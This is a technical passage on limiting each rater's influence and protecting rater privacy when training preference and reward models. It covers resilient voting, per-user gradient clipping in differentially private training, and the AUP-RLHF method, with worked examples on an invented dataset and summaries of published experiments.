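V is the variance of the individual estimate, and τ² is the true variance between raters. Raj estimated τ² by subtracting the average V from the observed variance of the lines' slopes. For a simple average of m labels, ω equals ρ times the worth of those labels, so at ρ = 0.05 a prolific rater's own estimate would get a weight of 95% and an ordinary rater's 57%.

For 1,394 participants, the typical error in predicting held-out ratings was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with separate lines, and 23.3 with the combination, which was 8.58% lower than with one line. The share of comparisons predicted correctly did not change, because a rising line never changes the order of two responses. The method therefore corrects for harsh and generous raters but not for raters who prefer different responses.

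Prolific raters could also dominate the average line, because Raj weights each person's slope by its precision. That precision grows without limit as the person gives more ratings, whereas minimum-variance weights level off. PRISM's quotas reduce this effect, but in a dataset as uneven as the invented one, the average line would be close to the pooled fit.

### A limit on how far one rater can move a score

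Weights limit a rater's influence on the total loss, but they set no fixed limit on the rater's influence on any one score in the finished model. If only one person has judged a response, that person determines its score whatever their weight. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) address this problem for voting systems where each voter scores only a few of many items. They call a method L-Lipschitz resilient if discarding any one voter's scores changes each item's final score by at most L. (This L is unrelated to the maximum length of the features.) F colluding voters can therefore change an item's score by at most F × L.

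The mean lacks this property, since one voter with an extreme enough score can move it anywhere. The median also lacks it: if equally many voters score an item 0 and 5, one more voter can decide which of the two it becomes. Allouah and colleagues therefore add a term to the median that pulls the result towards zero. Their quadratically regularised median is the number z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ |z − θₙ|

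where θₙ is voter n's score for the item and the sum covers everyone who scored it. Without the first term, the result would be the ordinary median.

The proof uses the slope of this function. At any z, the slope is z/L, plus 1 for each score below z and minus 1 for each score above it, and the minimum is where the slope crosses zero. Removing a voter changes the slope by at most 1 at every point. The z/L term makes the slope rise by at least 1 over every distance L, so the crossing point moves by at most L. A voter adds only one term to each item's function, so the limit on each item is the same whether the voter scored one item or 400.

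But the limit applies to each item separately. A voter who scores 400 items can move each of them by up to L, so prolific voters still have more influence overall. The researchers also prove a version with weighted votes, in which discarding a voter with weight w moves each item by at most wL. If a voter who scored m items had weight 1/m on each, the changes would add up to at most L.

The price of this limit is accuracy when an item has few voters. With L = 0.1, three voters who all score an item 1 produce a result of 0.3, and it takes ten of them to reach 1. The cost is higher when voters also use different scales. The researchers' full algorithm, Mehestan, converts each voter's scores to a range of 0 to 1, estimates a common scale by comparing voters on items they both scored, and then applies the regularised median. They prove that it recovers a unanimous ranking and the relative distances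 between items if each item has enough voters, and this number is proportional to 1/L:

(8/L) × (largest difference between two true scores / smallest non-zero difference)²

For true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, the ratio is 4, so with L = 0.1 the guarantee requires 1,280 voters per item. This number is sufficient but may not be necessary, and the researchers leave open whether a better algorithm could work with fewer.

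In simulations where 150 voters scored a small share of 300 items, setting L = 0.1 made Mehestan only slightly less accurate when everyone was honest, and much more accurate when some voters submitted random scores for every item. But when each voter had scored very few items, a simple median of rescaled scores did better than Mehestan, probably because too few voters had scored the same items.

A median also doesn't reflect the size of the minority. If every rater in the invented dataset scored style A as 1 or −1 depending on their preference, the regularised median with L = 0.1 would be −1, the majority's score, while the mean would be −0.6. Allouah and colleagues provide a resilient version of the mean that limits how far each score can be from the regularised median. This limit grows with the number of voters. With scores between −1 and 1 and L = 0.1, the resilient mean equals the ordinary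 mean when an item has at least 80 voters, so it would return −0.6 for the 100 raters.

Preference datasets rarely have enough overlap for Mehestan's accuracy guarantee, which requires every two raters to have scored at least two items in common, and each rater to have given those items different scores. Most comparisons in a typical dataset concern responses that only one rater has seen. The limit on each rater's influence would still hold, but with one rater per response and L = 0.1, no score could differ from zero by more than 0.1.

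## Clipping each rater's combined gradient

The average of a rater's gradients is never longer than the longest of them, but a single gradient in a large neural network has no fixed maximum length. A developer who wants a firm limit can clip each rater's average to a maximum length C. Chua and colleagues add noise to the clipped averages, which gives user-level differential privacy, and call the method user-wise DP-SGD.

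### One training step

Before training, the developer chooses ε, δ, the number of steps, the number of raters per step (n) and the number of comparisons per rater (k). As in ordinary DP-SGD, an accounting program then works out the noise as a multiple z of C. Each step runs as follows:

1. Draw n raters at random.
2. Draw up to k comparisons from each of them.
3. Compute the gradient of every comparison and average the gradients of each rater.
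4. Shorten every average longer than C to length C.
5. Add up the clipped averages, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC to every coordinate, and divide by n.
6. Move the weights by the result.

With n = 10, k = 10, C = 0.5 and z = 1 in the invented dataset, every comparison starts with a gradient of length 0.5. Each rater's labels all agree, so each rater's average gradient also has length 0.5 and clipping doesn't change it. Ten random raters include on average two prolific ones, who push towards A, and eight ordinary ones, who push towards B. The average step is therefore (8 − 2) × 0.5 / 10 = 0.3 towards B, and the noise has standard deviation 0.05. A batch of random comparisons would give an average step of the same length towards A.

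Clipping still exaggerates the majority, which is now the majority of raters. Without noise and with all 100 raters in every step, training on the invented dataset settles where 20 × 0.5 = 80 × p, so p = 0.125. The lead for A is then −1.95, compared with −1.39 when each rater has equal weight and there is no clipping.

### Averages, sums and raters with few labels

A developer could also clip the sum of a rater's gradients instead of the average. The maximum is C in both cases, but the number of labels affects whether a rater's sum reaches it. At the first step, a prolific rater's gradients sum to 200 and an ordinary rater's to 12.5. If C is 100, the prolific raters push towards A with a total of 2,000 and the ordinary raters towards B with 1,000. If C is 12.5, the totals are 250 and 1,000. For raters this consistent, clipping the sum works like a contribution cap, and C = 12.5 is equivalent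 to a cap of 25 labels. Clipping the average gives both kinds of rater the same influence at any C.

This equality weakens when a rater's gradients point in different directions, because averages over few labels are then longer. Suppose every gradient has length 1, of which a component of 0.1 reflects the rater's stable taste and the rest is unrelated from one comparison to the next. The unrelated parts partly cancel, so the average over m labels has a typical length of

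√(0.01 + 0.99/m)

A rater's average gradient has length 1 for a single label, 0.22 for 25 labels and 0.11 for 400. With C = 0.1, clipping shrinks the average to 45% of its length for an ordinary rater with 25 labels and to 90% for a prolific rater with 400. The prolific rater's taste therefore counts twice as much, although both raters have the same limit.

Drawing k comparisons from each rater solves this for raters who have at least k. With k = 25, all 100 raters in the invented dataset would have average gradients of about the same length. Raters with fewer than k comparisons would still lose more to clipping than the others.

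### Origins in federated learning

Clipping by person comes from federated learning, in which phones train a shared model without sending their owners' data to a server. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) developed the method for keyboards that predict the next word, in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*. Each phone downloads the model, trains it on its owner's text and returns the change in the weights. This change combines everything one person contributed, so it is a natural place to apply a per-person limit.

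The researchers clip each person's change to a maximum length S, average the changes and add noise. They select each person independently with probability q, so the number of people in a round varies. They divide the sum by the expected number of people instead of the actual number. If they divided by the actual number, removing a person would change both the sum and the denominator, and their bound on that person's effect would be at least twice as large.

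Their algorithm can also give more weight to people with more data, up to a limit. A person with nₖ examples gets the weight

wₖ = min(nₖ / ŵ, 1)

and one person's largest effect on a round is S/(qW), where W is the sum of all the weights. In the invented dataset, ŵ = 400 gives prolific raters a weight of 1 and ordinary raters 0.0625, so W is 25 and the prolific raters keep 80% of the weight. With ŵ = 25 everyone has a weight of 1, W is 100 and the prolific raters have 20%. The setting that favours prolific raters also requires four times as much noise.

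McMahan and colleagues tested the method on posts by 763,430 Reddit users with a model of 1.35 million parameters. Its top prediction for the next word was correct 17.62% of the time without privacy and 17.49% of the time at ε = 4.6. The private version needs about 5,000 users per round instead of 100, and roughly 60 times as much computation in total. The researchers estimated its accuracy from a smaller run with 100 users per round and the noise level of the 5,000-user version. They had checked that runs with 100 and 1,250 users gave nearly identical results at the same noise.

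They also gave every user exactly 1,600 tokens (words or parts of words), so the experiment did not test the method on prolific users. In *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data*, Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues (2020) later described their next-word prediction model as the first at consumer scale to be trained with this method.

### One rater's largest effect on a step

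In user-wise DP-SGD, removing one rater takes one clipped average out of the sum. This changes the sum by at most C and the step by at most C/n, whether the rater gave 25 labels or 400. If the developer clips each comparison instead, and k of the rater's comparisons fall in a batch of B, the step can change by up to kC/B.

The two limits are equal when B = nk. For example, ten raters with ten comparisons each make a batch of 100, and removing one rater changes the step by at most C/10 under either method. But when the developer samples comparisons at random, k is not fixed. A rater with 400 labels could in principle fill a whole batch of 100, and the limit would then be C.

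Such a batch is extremely unlikely, so typical effects are more informative. The table compares the two methods in the invented dataset at 100 comparisons per step. The average effect is the largest effect the rater could have at each step, averaged over all steps, including those without the rater.

| Rater | Clip each rater's average: steps with the rater | Average effect | Clip each comparison: steps with the rater | Average effect |
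|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 10% | 0.01C | 98% | 0.04C |
| Ordinary | 10% | 0.01C | 22% | 0.0025C |

Clipping each comparison gives raters influence in proportion to their labels, 16 to one, while clipping averages gives everyone 1%.

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) compares the same two methods, under the names example-level sampling and user-level sampling. In example-level sampling, the developer first caps each person's examples at G, then runs ordinary DP-SGD with enough noise to protect all G at once. Group privacy greatly overestimates the noise needed, so Charles and colleagues calculated exactly how much is required.

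Their argument considers the worst case, in which all of a person's gradients have length C and point the same way. Without that person, the noisy sum along this direction follows a bell curve. With the person, the curve's centre moves by C times the number of that person's examples in the batch, which is random. If a rater has 25 comparisons and each has a 10% chance of entering the batch, the number is most often two or three, and it is 25 only once in 10²⁵ batches. Comparing the two distributions over all the steps gives ε and δ. The result cannot be improved, because in some settings the algorithm would violate any smaller δ.

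In an example with 2,000 steps and a 1% sampling rate, the exact ε grows almost in proportion to the cap G, while the ε from group privacy grows exponentially. The same calculation applies to user-level sampling, where a rater is either absent from the batch or present with the full effect of C.

The developer can then compare the noise of the two methods. Write z₁ and C₁ for the noise multiple and clipping length when clipping each comparison, and z₂ and C₂ for those when clipping averages. In a batch of B = nk comparisons, the first method adds less noise whenever

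z₁C₁ < k z₂C₂

Charles and colleagues conjecture that z₁ is at most k times z₂ when both methods use all of each person's data, and they prove a weaker version. If the conjecture holds and the clipping lengths are equal, clipping each comparison needs no more noise than clipping averages. Averaging helps only if it shortens the gradients, so that the developer can choose a smaller C₂. If a person's k gradients point in unrelated directions, their average is shorter by a factor of up to √k. Charles and colleagues calculate that clipping averages needs less noise in this case when ε is small or batches are large.

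A rater whose labels always reward the same feature has gradients that all point the same way, so averaging does not shorten them. For the invented dataset, user-wise DP-SGD therefore has no advantage in noise, but it does give all raters equal influence. On real comparisons, with varied prompts and a model with many weights, most of a rater's gradients probably differ enough for averaging to help.

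### Adding up the privacy loss over many steps

The limit of C/n applies to one step, but training takes many steps and a rater may take part in a large number of them. Each appearance reveals a little more, so the developer has to add up the privacy loss over the whole run. Random sampling reduces the total, because an observer doesn't know which steps a given person took part in. McMahan and colleagues calculated upper bounds on ε for different numbers of rounds:

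| Users | Users per round | z | ε after 1 round | 1,000 rounds | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.97 | 1.07 | 1.18 | 7.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.39 | 8.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 1.73 | 3.06 | 8.49 | 187.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 1.95 |

After 10,000 rounds, ε is only slightly higher than after the first round if each round uses 0.1% of the users, but it reaches 8.49 if each round uses 1%. With a pool of 100 raters, even a round with one rater uses 1% of them.

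Suppose instead that all 100 raters take part in each of 100 steps, with C = 0.5. A single step at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 needs a noise multiple of about 3.7, and 100 steps need √100 times as much, or 37. The noise on each weight then has a standard deviation of 37 × 0.5 / 100, or about 0.19, per step. This is tolerable for the one weight in the invented dataset, because the first step has a length of 0.3 and the noise partly cancels over 100 steps. With a million trained weights, the noise vector is about 190 long, while the average of the clipped gradients is at most 0.5 long. With 100,000 raters, the noise would be a thousand times shorter.

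This is why experiments on user-level privacy need so many people. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) reports that they commonly use about 100,000 users. It calls a dataset with about 150 users "definitely too small" and one with about 3,000 still rather small. Most teams of paid annotators are closer in size to the 150-user dataset, but a product that collects votes from its customers could reach 100,000.

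*Privacy Amplification by Structured Subsampling for Deep Differentially Private Time Series Forecasting* (2025) points out that the privacy calculations of Chua and colleagues and of Charles and colleagues don't count the privacy gained from drawing a random part of a person's data. If someone had altered 40 of a prolific rater's 400 labels, a random draw of ten would miss all 40 about a third of the time. The standard guarantee doesn't account for that chance, because it covers a change to all 400 labels.

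The calculations also assume that the developer draws each batch independently at random, but both experiments shuffled the data and went through it in order, which is simpler. Shuffling can give worse privacy than independent sampling, so Charles and colleagues advise against reporting ε values calculated this way as guarantees for sensitive data, although they consider them fair for comparing methods.

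### Clipping without noise

A developer who only wants to limit influence can clip each rater's average gradient and add no noise. Each participating rater can then directly move the weights by at most the learning rate times C/n per step. This doesn't limit how much the final model depends on that rater, because changing an early step also changes the other raters' later gradients. Small differences can grow during the training of a neural network, so no simple formula converts the limit per step into a limit on the final model.

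Clipping alone gives no privacy either. In the invented dataset, equal weights give a lead for A of −1.386, and removing one prolific rater changes it to −1.438. The difference is small, but training without noise would produce it every time. Anyone who knew the labels of the other 99 raters could compute both numbers and tell whether that rater took part. Noise with a standard deviation several times larger than the difference would hide it and make the limit on influence provable for the finished model.

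Clipping without noise appears to reduce accuracy only slightly when people contribute equal amounts. McMahan and colleagues tried it on the Reddit data, and maximum update lengths between 10 and 20 had at most a small effect on how fast the model learned. The choice of maximum matters more with noise, because a low maximum distorts the updates and a high one requires more noise. They got better results by lowering both the maximum and the noise late in training, which leaves the privacy loss of each round unchanged.

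### Emails and book summaries

Chua and colleagues compared a cap combined with per-example clipping against user-wise DP-SGD on two text datasets. One had 240,173 Enron emails, with each sender as a user. The median sender wrote two emails and the most active wrote 5,049. The other had 9,600 book summaries, with each book standing in for a user because the authors' names were missing.

The researchers trained the smallest version (125 million parameters) of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The table gives perplexity on emails for different values of k, the number of emails per sender.

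| Method and ε | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap, no noise | 23.00 | 19.88 | 19.53 |
| Cap, ε = 8 | 30.13 | 28.74 | 28.51 |
| Cap, ε = 1 | 35.67 | 34.26 | 35.23 |
| User-wise DP-SGD, no noise | 22.87 | 19.67 | 18.64 |
| User-wise DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 30.12 | 30.29 | 29.87 |
| User-wise DP-SGD, ε = 1 | 34.37 | 35.02 | 34.01 |

Without noise, more emails per sender improve the model under both methods. With a cap and strict privacy, the extra noise eventually harms the model more than the extra data helps it. At ε = 1, a cap of ten gives a worse model than a cap of five but a better one than a cap of two. The harm from raising the cap is clearer on the book summaries, where the perplexity of a larger GPT-2 model at ε = 1 rose steadily from 21.83 at k = 2 to 22.87 at k = 50.

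In user-wise DP-SGD the noise depends on C and not on k, so taking more comparisons from each rater increases computation but doesn't weaken privacy. Chua and colleagues conclude that a larger k always helps. Their email results only partly support this, since k = 5 was worse than k = 2 at every privacy level.

After tuning, the two methods performed similarly. On emails at ε = 1, perplexity was 33.50 with the cap and 33.36 with user-wise DP-SGD. Privacy raised perplexity by nearly 15 points, since the best model without noise reached 18.64. User-wise DP-SGD was also slightly better at the other privacy levels, except on the book summaries at ε = 8, where the cap was better by 0.02.

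Even this small lead depends on the setup. User-wise DP-SGD did best when the researchers joined all of a sender's emails and drew random stretches of the combined text. Preference data has no equivalent, because a comparison is a single unit. In tests before the final tuning, with both methods drawing ten whole emails per sender at random, the cap was better at ε = 8 (28.51 against 30.22) and slightly better at ε = 3, while user-wise DP-SGD was better at ε = 1.

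User-wise DP-SGD did have the practical advantage of being less sensitive to the choice of C. Averages vary less in length than single gradients, so a badly chosen C hurts the results less. Both methods took only 4% to 9% more time per step than training without privacy, but user-wise DP-SGD needs software that can sample data by person.

These experiments measured text prediction, not preference learning. A single average also can't show whether the model worked as well for people who wrote two emails as for those who wrote thousands.

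### Larger datasets and models

Charles and colleagues worked with far more people, using 135.8 million posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions. They also used 708,241 news articles from 8,759 websites, treating each website as a user. They first trained a model with 350 million parameters on public web text, after removing text that overlapped with the two datasets. They then continued training on the private data and gave both methods the same number of gradients per step.

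On the Stack Overflow posts, clipping averages did at least as well as clipping examples in every setting, and its advantage was largest at small ε and with large batches. On the news articles, it did better in many settings but not all. Private training always improved on the public model. For the news articles, however, the researchers calculated the noise as if there were ten times as many websites, because the real number was too small.

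In *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (2025), Ganesh and Charles, two of the researchers, report that clipping examples was better on the news articles when the developer wanted more privacy or used little computation. The 2024 paper instead reports that clipping averages did especially well there when ε was small, meaning that privacy was strict. In both accounts, large batches favour clipping averages, but the effect of strict privacy on a dataset with few users remains unclear.

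For clipping examples, the best cap was close to the median number of examples per person: 128 on Stack Overflow and 16 on the news articles. This held at every ε the researchers tried, whereas Amin and colleagues found that no fixed percentile works for private counts at every ε. The median probably works well here because the noise in training depends on the largest share of the data that one person supplies. While most people have more labels than the cap, raising it adds data from most of them and hardly changes that share. Once most people have run out of labels, raising the cap increases the share of those who have more. In the invented dataset, the largest share is 1% at any cap up to 25, but 2.5% at a cap of 100 and 4% with no cap.

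A developer who clips each person's average gradient has to divide a fixed number of gradients between more people and more examples per person. On Stack Overflow at ε = 4, it was better to increase the number of people per step to 512 before taking more than one example from each. Charles and colleagues suggest starting with few people and few examples per person, then repeatedly doubling whichever number reduces the noise more. A team of 100 raters could not reach 512 people per step, so it would have to use the remaining computation on more comparisons per rater.

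Neither study tested a model as large as current language models. Chua and colleagues found the same trends in the medium and large versions of GPT-2, but Charles and colleagues tested many settings instead of larger models and left the effect of model size to future work. The 32-billion-parameter experiment by Jiang and colleagues does not fill this gap, because it protects single labels rather than people.

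## User-level privacy in reward learning: theory and experiments

User-wise DP-SGD adds the same noise regardless of how many labels each rater gives. Theorists have shown that the noise can shrink as raters give more labels, if the raters are alike. Zhang and colleagues used this result to build a method for training reward models.

### Why more labels can mean less noise

Suppose n raters each give m labels, all drawn independently from the same distribution. The raters' averages then differ only by chance, and the differences shrink in proportion to 1/√m. If each label has a 50% chance of favoring style A, the standard deviation of a rater's share of labels for A is 10 percentage points after 25 labels and 2.5 points after 400.

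The usual privacy calculation ignores this pattern. A rater's share could be anything from 0 to 1, so replacing one rater can move the average over raters by 1/n, and the noise has to hide a change of that size. If the developer can establish that all the shares lie within a distance τ of some common point, replacing one rater with another from the same range moves the average by at most 2τ/n. Noise in proportion to τ/n is then enough, and it falls as raters give more labels. (Here τ is a distance, unrelated to the variance τ² between raters in the weighting formulas.)

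Levy, Sun and colleagues (2021) prove in *Learning with User-Level Privacy* that, for estimating averages and for several kinds of model training, the error due to privacy falls in proportion to 1/√m as the number of labels per rater, m, grows, and in proportion to 1/n as the number of raters, n, grows. Quadrupling the labels per rater therefore halves this error, while quadrupling the raters divides it by four. For a fixed total of 10,000 labels, 400 raters with 25 labels each would give half the privacy error of 100 raters with 100 each.

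The gain from m disappears if people's distributions differ arbitrarily. Real data lies between the two cases, so Levy and colleagues advise collecting data from more people before collecting more from each. When people contribute unequal amounts, their bounds hold with the median contribution in place of m. The median in the invented dataset is 25, so the prolific raters' 7,500 extra labels don't improve the bound. Levy and colleagues also show that, with a fixed number of people, the error can't fall below a level proportional to e^(−εn), however much data each person supplies. With 100 raters, e^(−εn) is negligible at ε = 1 but about 0.14 at ε = 0.02.

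Some earlier results applied only when each person had enough data to solve the whole problem alone, which no rater has. Ghazi, Manurangsi and colleagues (2023), in *User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User*, study the case where each person has only a few examples. They give a general method for turning any algorithm with an example-level guarantee into one with a user-level guarantee. When each person contributes m examples, the method reduces the number of people needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about √m, so roughly 2,000 raters with 25 labels each could match the accuracy of 10,000 raters with one label each. Asi and Liu (2023), in *User-level Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, describe this method as computationally inefficient and develop a faster one for training.

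Training is harder than estimating one average because the developer needs a new average gradient at every step. Earlier methods estimated each average separately with a small part of the privacy budget, which required about √T/ε people for T steps. Asi and Liu instead test at each step whether people's average gradients lie close together. They use AboveThreshold, a standard tool that answers a series of yes-or-no questions and draws on the privacy budget only once, however many times the answer is yes. Training stops at the first no. The number of people required then grows only with the logarithm of T.

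### How AUP-RLHF works

Zhang and colleagues call their method AUP-RLHF. It gives user-level label DP, so the prompts and responses count as public. The reward model is linear, with d trainable weights on top of fixed features, and the theory assumes that one set of true weights generates every rater's labels through the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of b raters and average the gradients of each rater's labels.
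2. For every rater in the batch, count the raters whose averages lie within a distance τ, including the rater in question. Take the mean of these counts.
3. Add noise to this mean and compare it with a slightly noisy threshold of 4b/5. If it is lower, stop training.
4. Otherwise, count again with a distance of 2τ. Drop raters with fewer than b/2 neighbours and keep those with at least 2b/3. Between these limits, the chance of staying rises steadily from 0 to 1.
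5. Average the gradients of the remaining raters, add Gaussian noise in proportion to τ/b, and move the weights.

The method needs no clipping, because step 4 limits how far apart the remaining raters can be. A rater can stay only if more than half the batch lies within 2τ of that rater. Any two remaining raters therefore have at least one neighbour in common, so they are at most 4τ apart. Adding or removing one of them moves the average by at most about 4τ divided by the number who remain.

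The gradual rule in step 4 limits how much one rater can affect who else stays. Altering one rater changes every other rater's count by at most one, and so changes their chance of staying by at most 6/b, or 12 percentage points in a batch of 50. With a sharp cutoff, altering one rater could remove many others at once.

The full algorithm divides the raters into groups, each twice as large as the one before, and trains on the groups in turn. Each rater belongs to only one group, so training on each group can use the whole ε. The privacy guarantee holds whether or not the raters are alike. If they differ, the algorithm stops early or drops some of them, which makes the model worse.

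### Error bounds

The table gives the error in the weights that comes from privacy, omitting constants and logarithms. The lower bound applies to every algorithm with a user-level guarantee.

| Method | Error due to privacy | With four times the labels per rater | With four times the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized response | d√m / (√n ε) | Doubles | Halves |
| AUP-RLHF | d√d / (√m n ε) | Halves | Falls to a quarter |
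| Lower bound | √d / (√m n ε) | Halves | Falls to a quarter |

AUP-RLHF and the lower bound also include the ordinary sampling error, d/√(mn), which would exist without privacy. The first two rows differ by a factor of m√n/√d, which is about 67 in favour of AUP-RLHF with 1,800 raters, 50 labels each and 1,000 weights. Randomized response could do better with very few raters, few labels and a large model, because AUP-RLHF adds noise to every weight.

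The lower-bound argument compares two possible true reward models that differ by a small amount Δ in one weight. The distributions of a rater's m labels under the two models differ by at most about √m × Δ, so changing the labels of about n√mΔ raters can turn a typical dataset from the first model into a typical dataset from the second. A private algorithm cannot reliably detect a change in fewer than about 1/ε raters, so it cannot tell the two models apart when Δ is smaller than about 1/(√m n ε). An error of that size in each of d weights produces a total error of √d/(√m n ε).

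This bound and AUP-RLHF differ by a factor of d, the number of model weights. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to their assumption about how well the comparisons cover all directions of the feature space. Nobody has yet shown whether a better algorithm or a tighter lower bound would close it.

The logarithms missing from the table matter at realistic sizes. The theorem sets τ to

4L × log(n d m e^ε T / δ) / √m

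where L is the maximum length of a feature vector. Each gradient is at most 2L long, so no two raters' averages can be further apart than 4L. The theorem's τ is therefore smaller than the largest possible distance only if √m exceeds the logarithm. With 1,800 raters, 50 labels each, 1,000 weights, 200 steps, ε = 3 and δ = 0.00001, the logarithm is about 38 and √m is about 7. The theorem's τ would then be five times the largest possible distance, and it would become useful only with well over 1,000 labels per rater.

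The theorem also requires a minimum number of raters. With 25 labels per rater, 1,000 weights and ε = 1, the minimum is about 450, so the theorem does not cover a pool of 100 raters.

Developers who want to use the method should also check the noise formula, which appears to be the reciprocal of the correct one. As printed, the noise grows with ε and shrinks with the number of steps, although stricter privacy (a smaller ε) and longer training both require more noise. The formula probably did not affect the experiments, since Zhang and colleagues recommend a standard accounting program for calculating the noise in practice.

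### Experiments on sentiment and summaries

Zhang and colleagues tested AUP-RLHF on two tasks with two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B. In the first task, the model had to continue the opening words of a film review so that the review was positive. The data came from IMDb, a collection of positive and negative reviews. In the second task, the model summarised Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. For each reward model, the researchers took a small pretrained language model and trained only its last layer, which matches the linear model in the theory. They protected only the training of the reward model, and then tuned the language model with its scores in the usual way.

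The "users" were almost certainly not real people. The paper states that "we set each user's contributions at m=10" for the first task, with 2,500 users, and at 50 for the second, with 1,800 users. It mentions no rater identities, and real raters rarely give exactly equal numbers of labels. The first task's 25,000 labels (2,500 × 10) also match the number of reviews in IMDb's training set. If the researchers formed the users by dividing the data at random, every user's data had the same distribution, so the experiments tested the method under conditions that satisfy its main assumption.

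The researchers compared the noise that AUP-RLHF and user-wise DP-SGD add on the summarisation data. Each cell lists the number for AUP-RLHF first, then user-wise DP-SGD.

| ε | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 20 | m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 / 1.101 | 0.586 / 1.284 | 1.051 / 1.631 | 2.429 / 2.402 |
| 3 | 0.139 / 0.726 | 0.175 / 0.809 | 0.246 / 0.928 | 0.461 / 1.182 |
| 8 | 0.086 / 0.531 | 0.102 / 0.578 | 0.128 / 0.639 | 0.189 / 0.750 |

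AUP-RLHF adds less noise in every case except ε = 1 with 50 labels per user, where the two are nearly equal. But its noise grows with m, the number of labels per user, which seems to contradict the theory. Zhang and colleagues explain that they kept the total number of labels fixed, so more labels per user meant fewer users per step, and the loss of users outweighed the gain from each remaining user's more accurate average.

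This explanation does not account for the shrinking advantage over user-wise DP-SGD, which also loses users. If DP-SGD's clipping length had stayed the same, AUP-RLHF's advantage should have grown by a factor of about 3.2 between m = 5 and m = 50. At ε = 3, it instead fell from 5.2 times less noise to 2.6 times less. The comparison depends on τ and C, which the paper does not report.

On the summarisation task, GPT-4 compared each tuned model's summaries with those of the same model before preference training. At ε = 3, every private method had a win rate below 50%, so training on the private feedback made the summaries worse. AUP-RLHF reached 39% with Gemma-2-2B. At ε = 8 it reached 63%, ahead of randomized response, user-wise DP-SGD and a method based on group privacy. On the sentiment task, it also produced more positive reviews than the other private methods for the same amount of change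 to the language model.

These results show that the method is better than the competing methods. However, it improved the summaries only at ε = 8, a very weak privacy guarantee, so the results don't show that it works under strict privacy.

The agreement test may partly explain the poor result at ε = 3. The experiments used batches of 50 users, so the mean number of neighbours cannot exceed 50, and the threshold is 40. The published algorithm spends half the privacy budget on the test, which at ε = 3 adds noise with an average size of 2.7 to every check. Even if all 50 users agreed perfectly, a check would fail by chance about 1.2% of the time. Five passes over 1,800 users take 180 steps, so more than four in five runs would stop before the end. At ε = 8, fewer than one run in 100 would stop early. The paper doesn't report whether any runs stopped, and the code may differ from the published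 algorithm. A batch of several hundred users would remove the problem, because the margin between the highest possible mean and the threshold grows with the batch.

### Testing the assumption that averages lie close together

Chua and colleagues tested Asi and Liu's method on their book summaries and on their emails, which came from real senders. They measured τ/C, the ratio of the distance between people's average gradients to the clipping length of user-wise DP-SGD. At ε = 3, Asi and Liu's method needed less noise only when this ratio was below about 0.1, but the measured ratio was around 1. They conclude that the assumption of identically distributed data is too restrictive for real applications.

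The factor of ten comes mostly from the constants in the noise formula. With 200 steps, all n people included in every step, ε = 3 and δ = 0.00001, Asi and Liu's noise has a standard deviation of about 214τ/n. User-wise DP-SGD needs about 20C/n for the same guarantee against removing one person. Asi and Liu's noise is smaller only if τ is less than about a tenth of C.

Real differences between people may not be the main reason the measured ratio was so high. In the earlier example for clipping averages, stable taste makes up 0.1 of each gradient of length 1. If everyone has the same taste and gives 25 labels, two raters' averages are typically 0.28 apart, and each is about 0.22 long. A developer who sets C near that typical length gets a ratio of about 1.3, even though the raters are identical. Measuring distance from a common centre adds little here, because the averages are about as far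 from each other as from zero, and clipping already benefits from their shorter length. The ratio falls to 0.1 only when each rater gives nearly 20,000 labels.

Differences between raters limit the gain even with unlimited labels. The table gives the standard deviation of a rater's share for A when the population is evenly split. As before, ρ is the correlation between two labels from the same rater.

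| ρ | 25 labels | 400 labels | Unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (interchangeable raters) | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.112 |
| 1 (each rater always gives the same answer) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

At a correlation of only 0.05, going from 25 to 400 labels per rater narrows the spread of raters' averages by less than a quarter. If raters were interchangeable, the spread would shrink to a quarter of its original size. Levy and colleagues prove that their methods remain nearly optimal when every person's distribution is very close to a common one. In the invented dataset, whatever common distribution is chosen, some raters are at least 0.5 away from it on their distance scale of 0 to 1, so these results do not apply.

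Another difficulty arises when some raters give many more labels than others. In the example with gradients of length 1, the averages of two like-minded raters are about 0.07 apart if each gave 400 labels and about 0.28 apart if each gave 25. If the developer sets τ to suit the prolific raters, most ordinary raters look like outliers only because they gave fewer labels. Setting τ to suit the ordinary raters avoids this but loses the benefit of the extra labels. The developer could instead draw the same number of labels from everyone, but that also leaves most of the prolific raters' labels unused.

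### What happens to raters who disagree

Like weights based on agreement, outlier removal cannot separate honest minorities from careless raters, because it depends only on distance. In the invented dataset, an A-rater's average gradient and a B-rater's are 1 apart, whatever the model predicts. Suppose all 100 raters take part in every step and τ is below 0.5. The 80 B-raters have 80 neighbours each and the 20 A-raters have 20, so the mean count is 68. This is below the threshold of 80, so training stops at the first step, except that at ε = 1 the noise would let the first check pass about 14% of the time.

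When the minority is smaller, training continues without it. Suppose 1,000 raters take part in every step, and 100 of them always prefer A. The mean neighbour count is then 820, above the threshold of 800, so the test almost always passes at ε = 3. Each A-rater has only 100 neighbours but needs more than 500 to have any chance of staying, so the algorithm drops all of them at every step. The remaining raters all prefer B, so B's lead keeps growing throughout training. If all 1,000 raters had counted equally, the lead would have settled at ln 9, or about 2.2.

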